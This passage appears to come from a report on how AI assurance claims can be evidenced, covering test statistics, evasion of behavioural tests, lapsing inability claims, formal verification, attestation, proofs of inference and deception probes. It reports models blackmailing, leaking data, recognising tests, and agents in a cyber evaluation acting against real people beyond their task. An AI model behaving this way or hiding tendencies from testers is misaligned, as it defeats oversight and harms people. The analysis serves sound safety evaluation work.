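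Some engineers hoped to shorten the tests by repairing each fault as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli applied this idea to data from an experimental program, whose failure probability had fallen to about 0.08% per input after six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs in total to meet the flight-control requirement. But the rarest faults take the longest to find, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The projection also assumes that the trend from the first six repairs would hold for another 17.

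Testing is more practical for a system that acts rarely and can be run quickly. By the same calculation, if a system received one input a month and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, they would need 16 days. This does not help with a flight-control system, which receives at least ten inputs a second. It could help with an AI system that makes a few large decisions a year, but only if somebody could determine the right decision for each test just as quickly.

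Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered whether other evidence could make up for the limits of testing, including models of a system's structure and a record of good engineering practice. They concluded that combining such evidence with tests raises the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough for the most critical software. Testing on its own adds confidence slowly. Someone who initially treats every failure rate as equally likely and then sees *n* clean trials should give a probability of (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1) that the next *n* will also be clean, which approaches one half as *n* grows.

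Measurement can still be useful despite these results. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where such a number is available. In a 2025 workshop talk, Strigini recalled that Littlewood had challenged Airbus's 1980s claim of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight, asking how the company had turned a requirement into a fact. Writing out the probabilistic argument can show that a claim is outlandish, but it may also show that a more modest claim could be proved with some extra evidence. Scheduled air travel has been remarkably safe, as Strigini also points out, so a system may be far more reliable than anyone could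 have demonstrated beforehand.

Tests of AI systems can support claims about failures that happen once in a thousand uses, and sometimes once in a hundred thousand, but not once in a billion, even for ordinary kinds of failure.

### Why absence claims are different

The zero-failure limit assumes that a failure is as likely in a trial as in service. This is reasonable for mistakes such as misreading an account number, but not for a hidden property that appears only under conditions the test leaves out, or only when the model treats its input as real use rather than a test. More trials of the same kind provide no further evidence about such a property.

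Suppose the bank's assessor believes there is a 5% chance that the model has a hidden tendency to refuse valid requests when this saves the bank money. Let *d* be the detection rate, the probability that the tests would reveal the tendency if it were there. Assume also that the tests never raise a false alarm. After a clean record, Bayes' rule gives the remaining probability of the tendency as

0.05(1 − *d*) / (0.05(1 − *d*) + 0.95).

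If the tests would never reveal it, *d* is zero and the probability stays at 5%, however many tests the assessor has run. If they would reveal it half the time, the probability falls to about 2.6%.

The calculation is only as reliable as its two inputs. The 5% is an assumption, because nobody knows how often models acquire such tendencies. In principle, researchers can measure the detection rate by planting hidden tendencies in models and counting how many the tests catch. By the rule of 3/*n*, the tests would have to catch about 30 planted tendencies without a miss to support a detection rate of 90%.

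| Detection rate | Probability left after a clean record | Planted cases needed, all of them caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | none |
| 50% | 2.6% | 5 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 30 |
| 99% | 0.05% | 300 |
| 99.998% | about one in a million | 150,000 |

With a few hundred good planted cases, an assessor could reduce a 5% estimated chance of a hidden property to a much smaller one. Reducing it to one in a million is as impractical as it is for flight software. The planted cases would also have to resemble tendencies that arise by accident in training, and nobody can be sure that they do.

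Running several tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. If ten tests each had an independent 50% chance of revealing the tendency, ten clean results would reduce its probability from 5% to about 0.005%. But if half of such tendencies were of a kind that none of the ten tests could reveal, the probability could not fall below about 2.6%, however many similar tests the assessor added.

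### When a model can tell a test from real use

One reason many tests might fail together is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers blackmailed people or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their situation, and in which models distinguished tests from deployment. They list this awareness among the features of AI agents that make tests of behaviour insufficient. The evidence doesn't give a general rate at which models recognise tests that an assessor could put into the formula.

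A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use. It might even behave worse because it detects that no real person will come to harm, in which case the test would overstate the danger. But once testers know that a model can recognise their tests, they need some reason besides a clean test record to believe that its behaviour will carry over to real use.

Testers can remove some of the clues that a request is a test. The bank could mix test requests into the agent's ordinary work, copying them from real letters, including the spelling mistakes. This is easy for refunds, where the worst outcome is a wrong payment that staff can reverse. Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to disguise, because a realistic test may itself be dangerous.

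In 2026, AISI found that agents in a cyber evaluation had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, which went beyond their task. This happened in a small number of runs. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered their design. According to Thesis9, the models in the Zero Energy trials had no internet access, and the simulated network had no real users or cloud systems. These choices make a test safer, but a capable model might notice the differences from a real network.

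### How inability claims expire

An inability claim can be wrong even when the model does not deliberately underperform, because the result depends on how testers run the model, including its settings. When Kelly and colleagues let Gemini 3.6 Flash reason at length before answering, the share of question families it got entirely right rose from 8.0% to 44.7%. A test using only the quicker setting would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

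GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget, or different prompts. A short series of failures is also weak statistical evidence. If a model fails all 12 attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is still 22%, which would not deter an attacker who can make a few dozen attempts.

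A few months later, the claim no longer held for OpenAI's models as a whole. GPT-6 Astra solved the network in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so at less than half the median cost. The setup error may have contributed to these successes, but if the earlier model had the same head start, the contrast with it remains. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive, quoted by Constantin, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI network, which was small and weakly defended and had a planted route.

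OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, among other criteria, the model can carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". It announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the upcoming Astra model, and it later gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating. By announcing that it cannot rule out a level, a developer can withdraw its claim that a model lacks a capability as soon as the evidence becomes too weak, without waiting for somebody to demonstrate the capability.

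An inability claim can also fail for a model that hasn't changed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reported that the model's observed capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI later found that GPT-6 Astra could compromise AISI's own hardened network every time. The two findings are compatible, because the targets differed and AISI's setup error had given the model a foothold. But shortening Irregular's finding to "GPT-6 Astra cannot attack hardened targets" would have made it wrong. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at only 52% of its challenges on evading detection, hardly more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Zero Energy did not test that skill, since nobody was watching the network, so AISI's result gives no reason to think this weakness has gone.

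To be usable, a claim that a model cannot do something therefore needs an expiry condition. It should specify the model version, tools, reasoning setting, budget per attempt and number of attempts, and it should lapse when any of these improves or increases. Public models improve within months, so a claim based on last year's tests has probably lapsed. By contrast, the bank's agent cannot pay money into a new account because it has no tool to do so. That claim still holds after a model upgrade, as long as the more capable model cannot find a way around the restriction.

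### Would better tests be enough?

Many governments and companies see the shortage of evidence mainly as a shortage of good tests. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes this view as an emerging consensus. It cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current tests often fail to predict how systems perform in the real world because scores are inflated or the test differs too much from real conditions. The article's remedies include standard tests adapted to local languages and uses, testing throughout a system's life, and qualified examiners. It counts 11 jurisdictions that have set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies to do such work.

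These remedies would help with most of the claims in the bank's grid by producing error rates for the right populations, measured again after each update. Even Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for claims about bias and robustness.

One can reasonably argue that better tests could support absence claims. A model with a hidden objective has to conceal it in every test to avoid detection. If each test had an independent 1% chance of revealing the objective, 300 tests would have about a 95% chance of revealing it at least once. Testers can vary their scenarios, copy real use more closely, and measure their detection rate on planted cases. A decision to release a system also does not require certainty. A bank that accepts a small risk of fraud from its staff could reasonably accept a similar risk from an AI agent.

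The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the slips are independent. A model that conceals its objective in one test because it recognises the situation will probably do so in the next 299 if they contain the same clues. Seth and Sankarapu accept that deeper access has helped outside testers draw out more of what models can do, but they still object that a model could hide the property being tested. They call assurance "fragile" when an independent party cannot repeat the check or when the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim, though the claim may well be true.

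Their objection still allows a clean record to count as evidence, though not as proof, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can measure the detection rate well enough to use it. The obvious way to try is with planted cases, but a rate measured on this year's models may not hold for next year's, which may be better at recognising tests. Testers would have to measure it again for each new generation, just as they have to renew inability claims.

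For now, an assessor who has only behavioural evidence can follow Strigini's advice and make a more modest claim. The bank's assessor cannot certify that the model has no hidden tendency to refuse valid requests, but could report that the tests caught 28 of 30 planted tendencies of this kind and found none in the bank's model. This would be a claim about a method with a measured error rate, and another assessor could repeat the work.

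## Mathematical proofs and cryptographic records

Tests only sample what a system does, so they can always miss a failure. Mathematical proofs and cryptographic records can provide exact evidence. A proof covers every case in a stated set, even if the set is far too large to test. A cryptographic record lets somebody check which file a developer approved, or which computation produced an answer. However, both often establish something narrower than the claim a buyer or regulator has in mind.

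### Specifications and robustness proofs

A formal specification is a requirement written precisely enough for a program to check a proof of it. One for the bank's payment software might be:

for every request *r*, if the software pays *r*, then amount(*r*) < £200.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks each step of a proof against a small set of logical rules, no matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model that hallucinates can still write useful proofs, because the checker rejects every invalid one and the model has to try again.

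For neural networks, the most common specification is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Let *fᵢ*(*x*) be the score a network gives to class *i* for input *x*. If the network puts the input *x*⁰ in class *c*, it is robust at *x*⁰ within the radius ε when

*f꜀*(*x*) > *fᵢ*(*x*) for every other class *i* and every *x* with |*xⱼ* − *x*⁰*ⱼ*| ≤ ε for all *j*.

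Suppose a toy network reads two pixels of a mammogram, with brightness *x*₁ and *x*₂ between 0 and 1. It computes

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.7)

*m* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂

and reports cancer if *m* is positive. For pixels of 0.6 and 0.3, *m* is 0.4. If each pixel can move by up to 0.05, *h*₁ is at least 0.2 and *h*₂ at most 0.3, so *m* is at least 0.1. This short calculation proves that the answer stays the same for infinitely many images.

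With a radius of 0.08, the same calculation gives a lower limit of −0.08, which does not show whether the network is robust. The limit is too low because it combines the lowest *h*₁, which requires a dark first pixel, with the highest *h*₂, which requires a bright one. A verifier can split the first pixel's range into 0.52–0.56, 0.56–0.60 and 0.60–0.68. The lower limits are then 0.04, 0.08 and 0.08, all positive, so the network is robust at this radius too. The network is not robust at a radius of 0.11, because pixels of 0.49 and 0.41 give −0.04. Anyone can check this counterexample by running the network.

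### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Larger networks need many more splits, and verifiers often run out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how 13 tools performed on 3,373 tasks in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

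The networks in these tasks were mostly small by current standards.

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | A sentence keeps its class throughout a region that contains known rewordings |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice meets stated rules over whole ranges of flight conditions |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | An image keeps its label if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
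| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its label when one pixel, several or all of them change |

The vision transformers are the closest of these to a language model, but they have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Their designers simplified them to make verification possible. They also removed images that a basic method could verify or on which an attack could fool the model, so the overall share of solved tasks is a poor measure of how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary inputs.

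Verification has other limits besides network size. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove robustness. One network in the competition, trained by its designer to be easy to verify, classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255. A version for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each.

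Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong result or omitted a required counterexample. The winner did so once and the last-placed tool 955 times, partly because of a late bug. Part of the problem is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. The organisers include some tasks whose answers they know in advance, which can be used to measure a verifier's error rate. In the longer term, they want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

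Robustness is also different from correctness. If the mammogram network misses a cancer in an image, a robustness proof for that image shows that the network would also miss the cancer in every slightly altered copy.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee for networks that are too large for an exact proof. The user adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each, and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and one class comes up with probability at least *p*, where *p* is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that the most common answer then cannot change within the radius

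*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The radius here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels.

If σ is 0.25 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the user can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.989. The radius is 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57. An attacker could change one pixel value by about that much and stay within the radius, but if the change were spread evenly over an image with 150,528 pixel values, each could change by less than half of one of the usual 255 brightness steps. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the radius would rise only to about 0.95.

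The method needs no access to a network's internals and sets no limit on its size. However, it requires 100,000 runs for each input, and the noise reduces accuracy somewhat. The guarantee covers only the majority answer, not the original network's answer. Some tools in the competition similarly offer a statistical method that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Proofs about ordinary software

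Proofs about ordinary programs have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned the expected outcome of these tests into formal specifications. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them.

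EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. No amount of testing could show this. A billion random inputs without a crash would suggest a failure rate below about three in a billion on random inputs, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

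OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. The project took a few weeks, whereas experts spent years on seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines. But the seL4 proof establishes more, because it shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, not just that it never crashes.

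Computer-checked proofs in mathematics also take less effort to produce than they used to. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days.

The library proofs hold for a model of a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover faults caused by multiple threads, code loaded while the program runs, or malfunctioning hardware. Most real deployments use other processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are much more common. The security company Zellic believes this proof is the first of its kind.

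### When a proof covers the wrong thing

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof does not establish whether the formal model matches the real program or whether the specification expresses what people want. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with both problems, but their examples are convincing.

Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude wrote a model close to the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little in common with etcd's code. Formal models that leading AI systems wrote for such tasks scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

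In another example, a language model translated into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model made *x* a whole number without saying so. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. An AI agent rewarded for finished proofs has a reason to make changes like this.

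Human review of specifications helps but does not catch every defect. Vaughan (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote 77,700 lines of verified security software while a person directed them and compared the specifications with published standards. The prover accepted all 49,280 proof obligations, yet three defects remained. In one, an encoder for an encryption scheme was correct in only some of the cases it had to handle.

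An assessor who receives a proof should therefore start by reading the specification and its assumptions, and ask for an example that satisfies all the assumptions. No such example exists in the case of 3ˣ = 5.

### Why nobody can specify "harmless"

Memory errors can be specified because the processor's design determines whether a program has read memory that does not belong to it, but no comparable definition exists for harmless conduct.

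The bank might start by requiring that its agent never refuse a valid refund request. Whether a request is valid depends on the refund rules, whether the customer's story is believable, and facts outside the computer, such as whether a parcel arrived. The bank could replace "valid" with a formula, for example that the purchase is less than 30 days old and the shop has marked the item as returned. A proof would then cover only requests that meet the formula. A customer whose return was lost in the post would deserve the money, but the agent could refuse the refund without violating the specification. Tan notes that competent experts may legitimately disagree about whether an output meets a requirement, in which case no formula could satisfy them all.

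Another approach is to train a second network to recognise harmful answers and define "harmless" as whatever it accepts. This specification is formal, but it includes all of the second network's errors. A related difficulty arises with the competition's sentence classifiers, one of which recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that reads the list. The proof covers a box-shaped region around the lists for some known rewordings of a sentence, but a user's wording may fall outside it.

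Some parts of good conduct are easier to specify. The competition's new specification language can express requirements that compare two runs of the same network, such as that a larger input never produces a smaller output. The bank could require that its agent's decision stay the same when only the cost to the bank changes, which would capture part of what "no hidden tendency to save the bank money" means. This would be hard to prove because the agent's language model is vastly larger than any transformer in the competition. Programmers also divide ordinary code into parts with separate purposes, which can be verified one at a time. Training does not divide a model this way, which makes the model harder to verify than ordinary code.

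Proof therefore applies first to the software around a model. Tan cites Bloomfield and Rushby's idea of a guard, a simple component with strong assurance, which checks the actions of one with weak assurance. The bank could prove that its payment software never pays one customer more than £200 in any 30 days. That limit would stop an agent from paying a customer £199 forty times in that period, but it would not help a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses.

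### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to build AI systems around such proofs from the start. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, or a limit on the probability of harm. Either result holds relative to the world model.

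The proposal is most convincing where physics and engineering already provide the specification. In one set of competition tasks, neural networks predict the settings of an electricity grid, and the verifier tries to prove that, for a range of demand, the predictions do not exceed the limits on power lines, generators and voltages by more than a set tolerance. Proofs also take fewer and fewer resources to produce, which weakens what used to be a strong objection to the programme.

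Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world, and that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model. The gap between proof and the physical world arises even for a simple machine. In another set of competition tasks, the verifier tries to prove that a controller keeps a small drone stable, but the drone in the proof is a neural network that researchers trained to imitate a drone's motion in two dimensions. A successful proof would apply to that network and not necessarily to a real drone.

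Engineers have always worked with approximate models, and the proposal allows for uncertainty in the world model. The bank could also leave its customers out of the model and prove only what the agent can do to accounts. These points support pursuing the programme for grids, aircraft and payment systems. They give less reason to expect guarantees for an assistant that talks to people, because the main harms depend on what people believe and do, which no available world model predicts well enough. Restricting the assistant to actions with a proof would provide a guarantee but remove much of what makes it useful.

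### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Cryptographic records avoid the specification problem because they don't involve claims about good conduct. The simplest is a hash, a short string that a standard procedure computes from a file. Changing a single weight in a model changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash if the hash function is sound. A developer signs a model by combining its hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key approved that exact file.

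Signing works for models of any size, since hashing takes little longer than reading the file. At two gigabytes a second, hashing a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each takes about half a minute. But a signature does not show which file a supplier's server has loaded. A dishonest supplier could send the right signature with answers from a cheaper model.

Attestation addresses this with trusted hardware. The chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When the chip starts a sealed environment, it hashes the code and model loaded there. On request, it signs a report containing these hashes and a fresh random number from the customer. The random number prevents the supplier from reusing an old report. The customer checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the expected ones. To tie an individual answer to the report, the sealed environment has to sign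 the answer with a key identified in the report.

Producing the signature takes almost no computation, but the supplier needs suitable chips and may lose some speed. The protected memory available across the chips is the main limit on model size. Attestation proves which code and model a genuine chip loaded, if the manufacturer is honest and nobody has extracted the key or tampered with the chip. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues cautioned that independent testers have hardly examined how well AI chips resist such attacks.

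### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, formulates the claim as

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *y* is the answer, *x* the prompt, *r* a random seed that the server did not choose, and *W* the weights. The developer fixes *W* in advance by publishing a commitment, a kind of hash that also lets a server prove facts about parts of the file.

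These proofs work because a false equation rarely passes a random check. Suppose a server claims that the product of two large matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. A verifier can choose a random vector *v* and compare *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*, which takes much less computation than multiplying the matrices. If *C* is wrong and each entry of *v* can take *q* values in a suitable finite number system, the two results match with probability at most 1/*q*. Solberg's system, Sable, combines related checks on every layer of a language model. Solberg calculates that the chance of a false proof passing at any step is about 2⁻¹⁰³.

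Sable used one graphics processor to prove the computation of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens (word fragments) in 92.5 seconds. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and a proof for a request of this length costs 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and an ordinary processor core takes 19 seconds to check it.

| System | Model | Reported proving performance |
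|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 104 seconds for 16 tokens, without a graphics processor |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second, in batches |

The DeepProve figure comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the zkLLM figure from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the last two from Solberg. The rows differ in hardware, text length and what the system proves, so they are only a rough guide to progress. FlashProve, from Anthropic, handles the largest model, Llama 4 Maverick, although that model uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

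Much of the computation comes from attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. The number of token pairs grows with the square of the sequence length, and attention accounts for about half of Sable's computation at 16,384 tokens. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model layer by layer, also identifies attention as the bottleneck.

A supplier can save money by proving only part of each computation or only some of the answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol that reveals only the values along a path through the network. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds, but a single check could miss a change elsewhere in the network. The bank could instead keep all the answers and later demand full proofs for a random 1% of them. At Sable's rates, proving would then cost about half as much as computing the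 answers. If the supplier had used another model for 1% of the answers, the bank would need about 300 proofs for a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution.

A proof can also establish less than a customer expects. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of a reply. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard, but a reply that the server cut short would still pass. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops and how the server used the random seed.

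Confidentiality adds further burdens. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Sable's proofs lack this property and would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg intends them for auditors and for models with public weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) has no such limit but needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, which would be nearly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick.

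### Proofs about training data

A developer can hash a training dataset and publish the result, which later proves that nobody has changed the dataset since. Proving that a particular model came from that dataset is much harder. A complete proof would start from known initial weights and cover every update to them:

*Wₜ*₊₁ = *U*(*Wₜ*, *Dₜ*),

where *Dₜ* is the batch of data for step *t* and *U* is the training procedure. If the proof covered every step, no other data could have influenced the result.

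*zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for zero-knowledge proofs of training, handles models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. It covers only part of the computation, and proving that part for a 512-token challenge takes 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest. At the rate for the largest model, one prover would need about 8,000 years for a trillion tokens, and developers train large models on more than that. A verifier therefore has to rely on samples, which can miss a small amount of extra data.

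The bank's claim about past refund cases is easier to support. The supplier refuses to reveal which cases it selected, but it could commit to the list and prove in zero knowledge that it contains none of the decisions the bank later reversed. This would protect the trade secret and close part of the access gap. The bank would still need evidence that the supplier used this list and no other. A proof of the fine-tuning might be feasible, since fine-tuning involves far less data than the original training.

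### Is the model in service the one the assessor tested?

The bank's assessor could use these methods to check the claim as follows:

1. The assessor hashes a package that contains the weights, the agent's instructions and settings, and the code that runs the model.
2. The assessor tests exactly this package, signs the hash and publishes both the hash and the test results.
3. When the bank sends a request, it includes a fresh random number.
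4. The supplier returns the answer with an attestation report or a proof of inference.
5. The bank checks the report or proof and compares it with the published hash or commitment.

Hashing the weights alone would not be enough, because the agent would behave differently with the same weights if the supplier added the instruction "refuse when in doubt". With a proof of inference, the bank has to check that the prompt covered by the proof contains the approved instructions and nothing else.

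When a system uses proofs of inference, the assessor also has to test the version of the model that will be in service, because it may differ from the original. Language models normally compute with rounded decimal numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. Sable avoids this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text, this version and the original had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. For two related models, scores on two benchmarks stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original. The differences may be harmless, but a proof about the whole-number version does not show that the original's test results apply to it.

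Suppose all of this works, but the model has a hidden tendency to refuse valid requests when refusing saves the bank money, and the assessor's tests miss it. Every later answer, including every wrongful refusal, comes with a valid proof, because the tested model did produce it. The proofs would be equally valid if the model had no such tendency, so in Bloomfield and Rushby's measure they have zero weight as evidence for the claim that the model is good.

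These records are still valuable to the bank, because without them the 970 successful payments in 1,000 tests might have come from a model that is no longer in service. But they don't make up for anything the tests missed.

### Settled, too costly or impossible to specify

| Claim | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model file is the one the developer signed | Settled | Hashing and signing are cheap at any size |
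| The payment software rejects every refund of £200 or more | Settled once somebody writes the proof | The specification is short and the software is ordinary code |
| A small image classifier keeps its label under tiny changes | Settled for many inputs | Verifiers can finish the search |
| Every answer from a large hosted model comes from the tested weights | Too costly at scale | Proving takes many times as long as answering |
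| The developer trained the model on this dataset and nothing else | Too costly at scale | A complete proof has to cover every training step |
| The agent's decision never depends on the cost to the bank | Too costly at scale | Verifiers handle only very small transformers |
| The agent refuses no valid request | Nobody can fully specify it | Validity depends on judgement and on facts outside the computer |
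| The agent is harmless | Nobody can specify it | People have no complete definition to formalise |

Claims that take too many resources to verify belong to the gap type in which a method exists but is not used, although high resource demands are a more defensible reason than neglect for not using it. Attestation fits none of the table's three states. It is precise and needs few enough resources to be used for every answer, but it still lacks validation on AI chips.

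The middle group is likely to shrink as provers get faster. Sable is already 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. Faster provers will not help with the last two claims, because a proof requires a specification and these claims have none. The bank can make progress on them only by proving something narrower, such as a spending limit, and finding other evidence for the rest.

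## Evidence from inside the model

An assessor who can see a model's weights and activations can look for deception or a hidden objective in its computations as well as in its answers. This could help where behavioural tests fall short, because an objective that the answers conceal may still leave traces in the computations. Seth and Sankarapu propose three techniques as assurance evidence: linear probes, activation patching, and comparing a model before and after training.

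### How the techniques work

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, whose values every layer reads and adds to. This list is part of the model's activations.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. To build one for deception, researchers follow these steps:

1. They collect responses that they can label as honest or deceptive.
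2. They run the model on each response and record the activations at one layer.
3. They find a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive responses and low for honest ones.
4. They choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.
5. They measure its errors on responses that they did not use in the earlier steps.

If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the score is

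*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*.

For activations of 2 and 1, weights of 1.5 and −1, and a constant of −1, the probe's score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but calculating the score still takes very little computation. A probe finds only a correlation, so the information it reads may have no influence on what the model does.

Activation patching tests for such an influence. Suppose the bank's agent pays 95% of valid requests when a shop bears the cost of the refund, but only 60% of otherwise identical requests when the bank bears it. The assessor runs the shop's version and stores the output of one component, such as a group of neurons in layer 20. The assessor then runs the bank's version and overwrites the same component's output with the stored values. If the agent now pays 88% of the time, the patch has restored

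(88 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 80%

of the difference, so this component probably carries much of the information about who bears the cost. However, patching needs a difference in behaviour to explain. If the agent hides its tendency during the test and pays 95% of both kinds of request, there is nothing to restore.

In a training comparison, the assessor runs the same inputs through the model before and after a stage of training and looks for internal changes. A change that appears mainly on requests that cost the bank money would be worth investigating. The assessor needs both versions of the weights, and would miss a tendency the model already had before that stage.

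In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared models with their earlier versions neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also studied public models that had been trained further to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Most of the training methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a claim that a model lacks a capability is weak if it relies on such training.

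### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

In an often-cited 2025 paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on a model instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in scenarios where the model might deceive without being told to. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, and its boss later asks whether it used inside information. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%.

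AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It does not depend on how common deception is, but the value of an alarm does. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, the probe catches 97% of deceptive responses, and it raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. The share of alarms that are true is

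(0.001 × 0.97) / (0.001 × 0.97 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%.

| Deceptive responses | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 97% |
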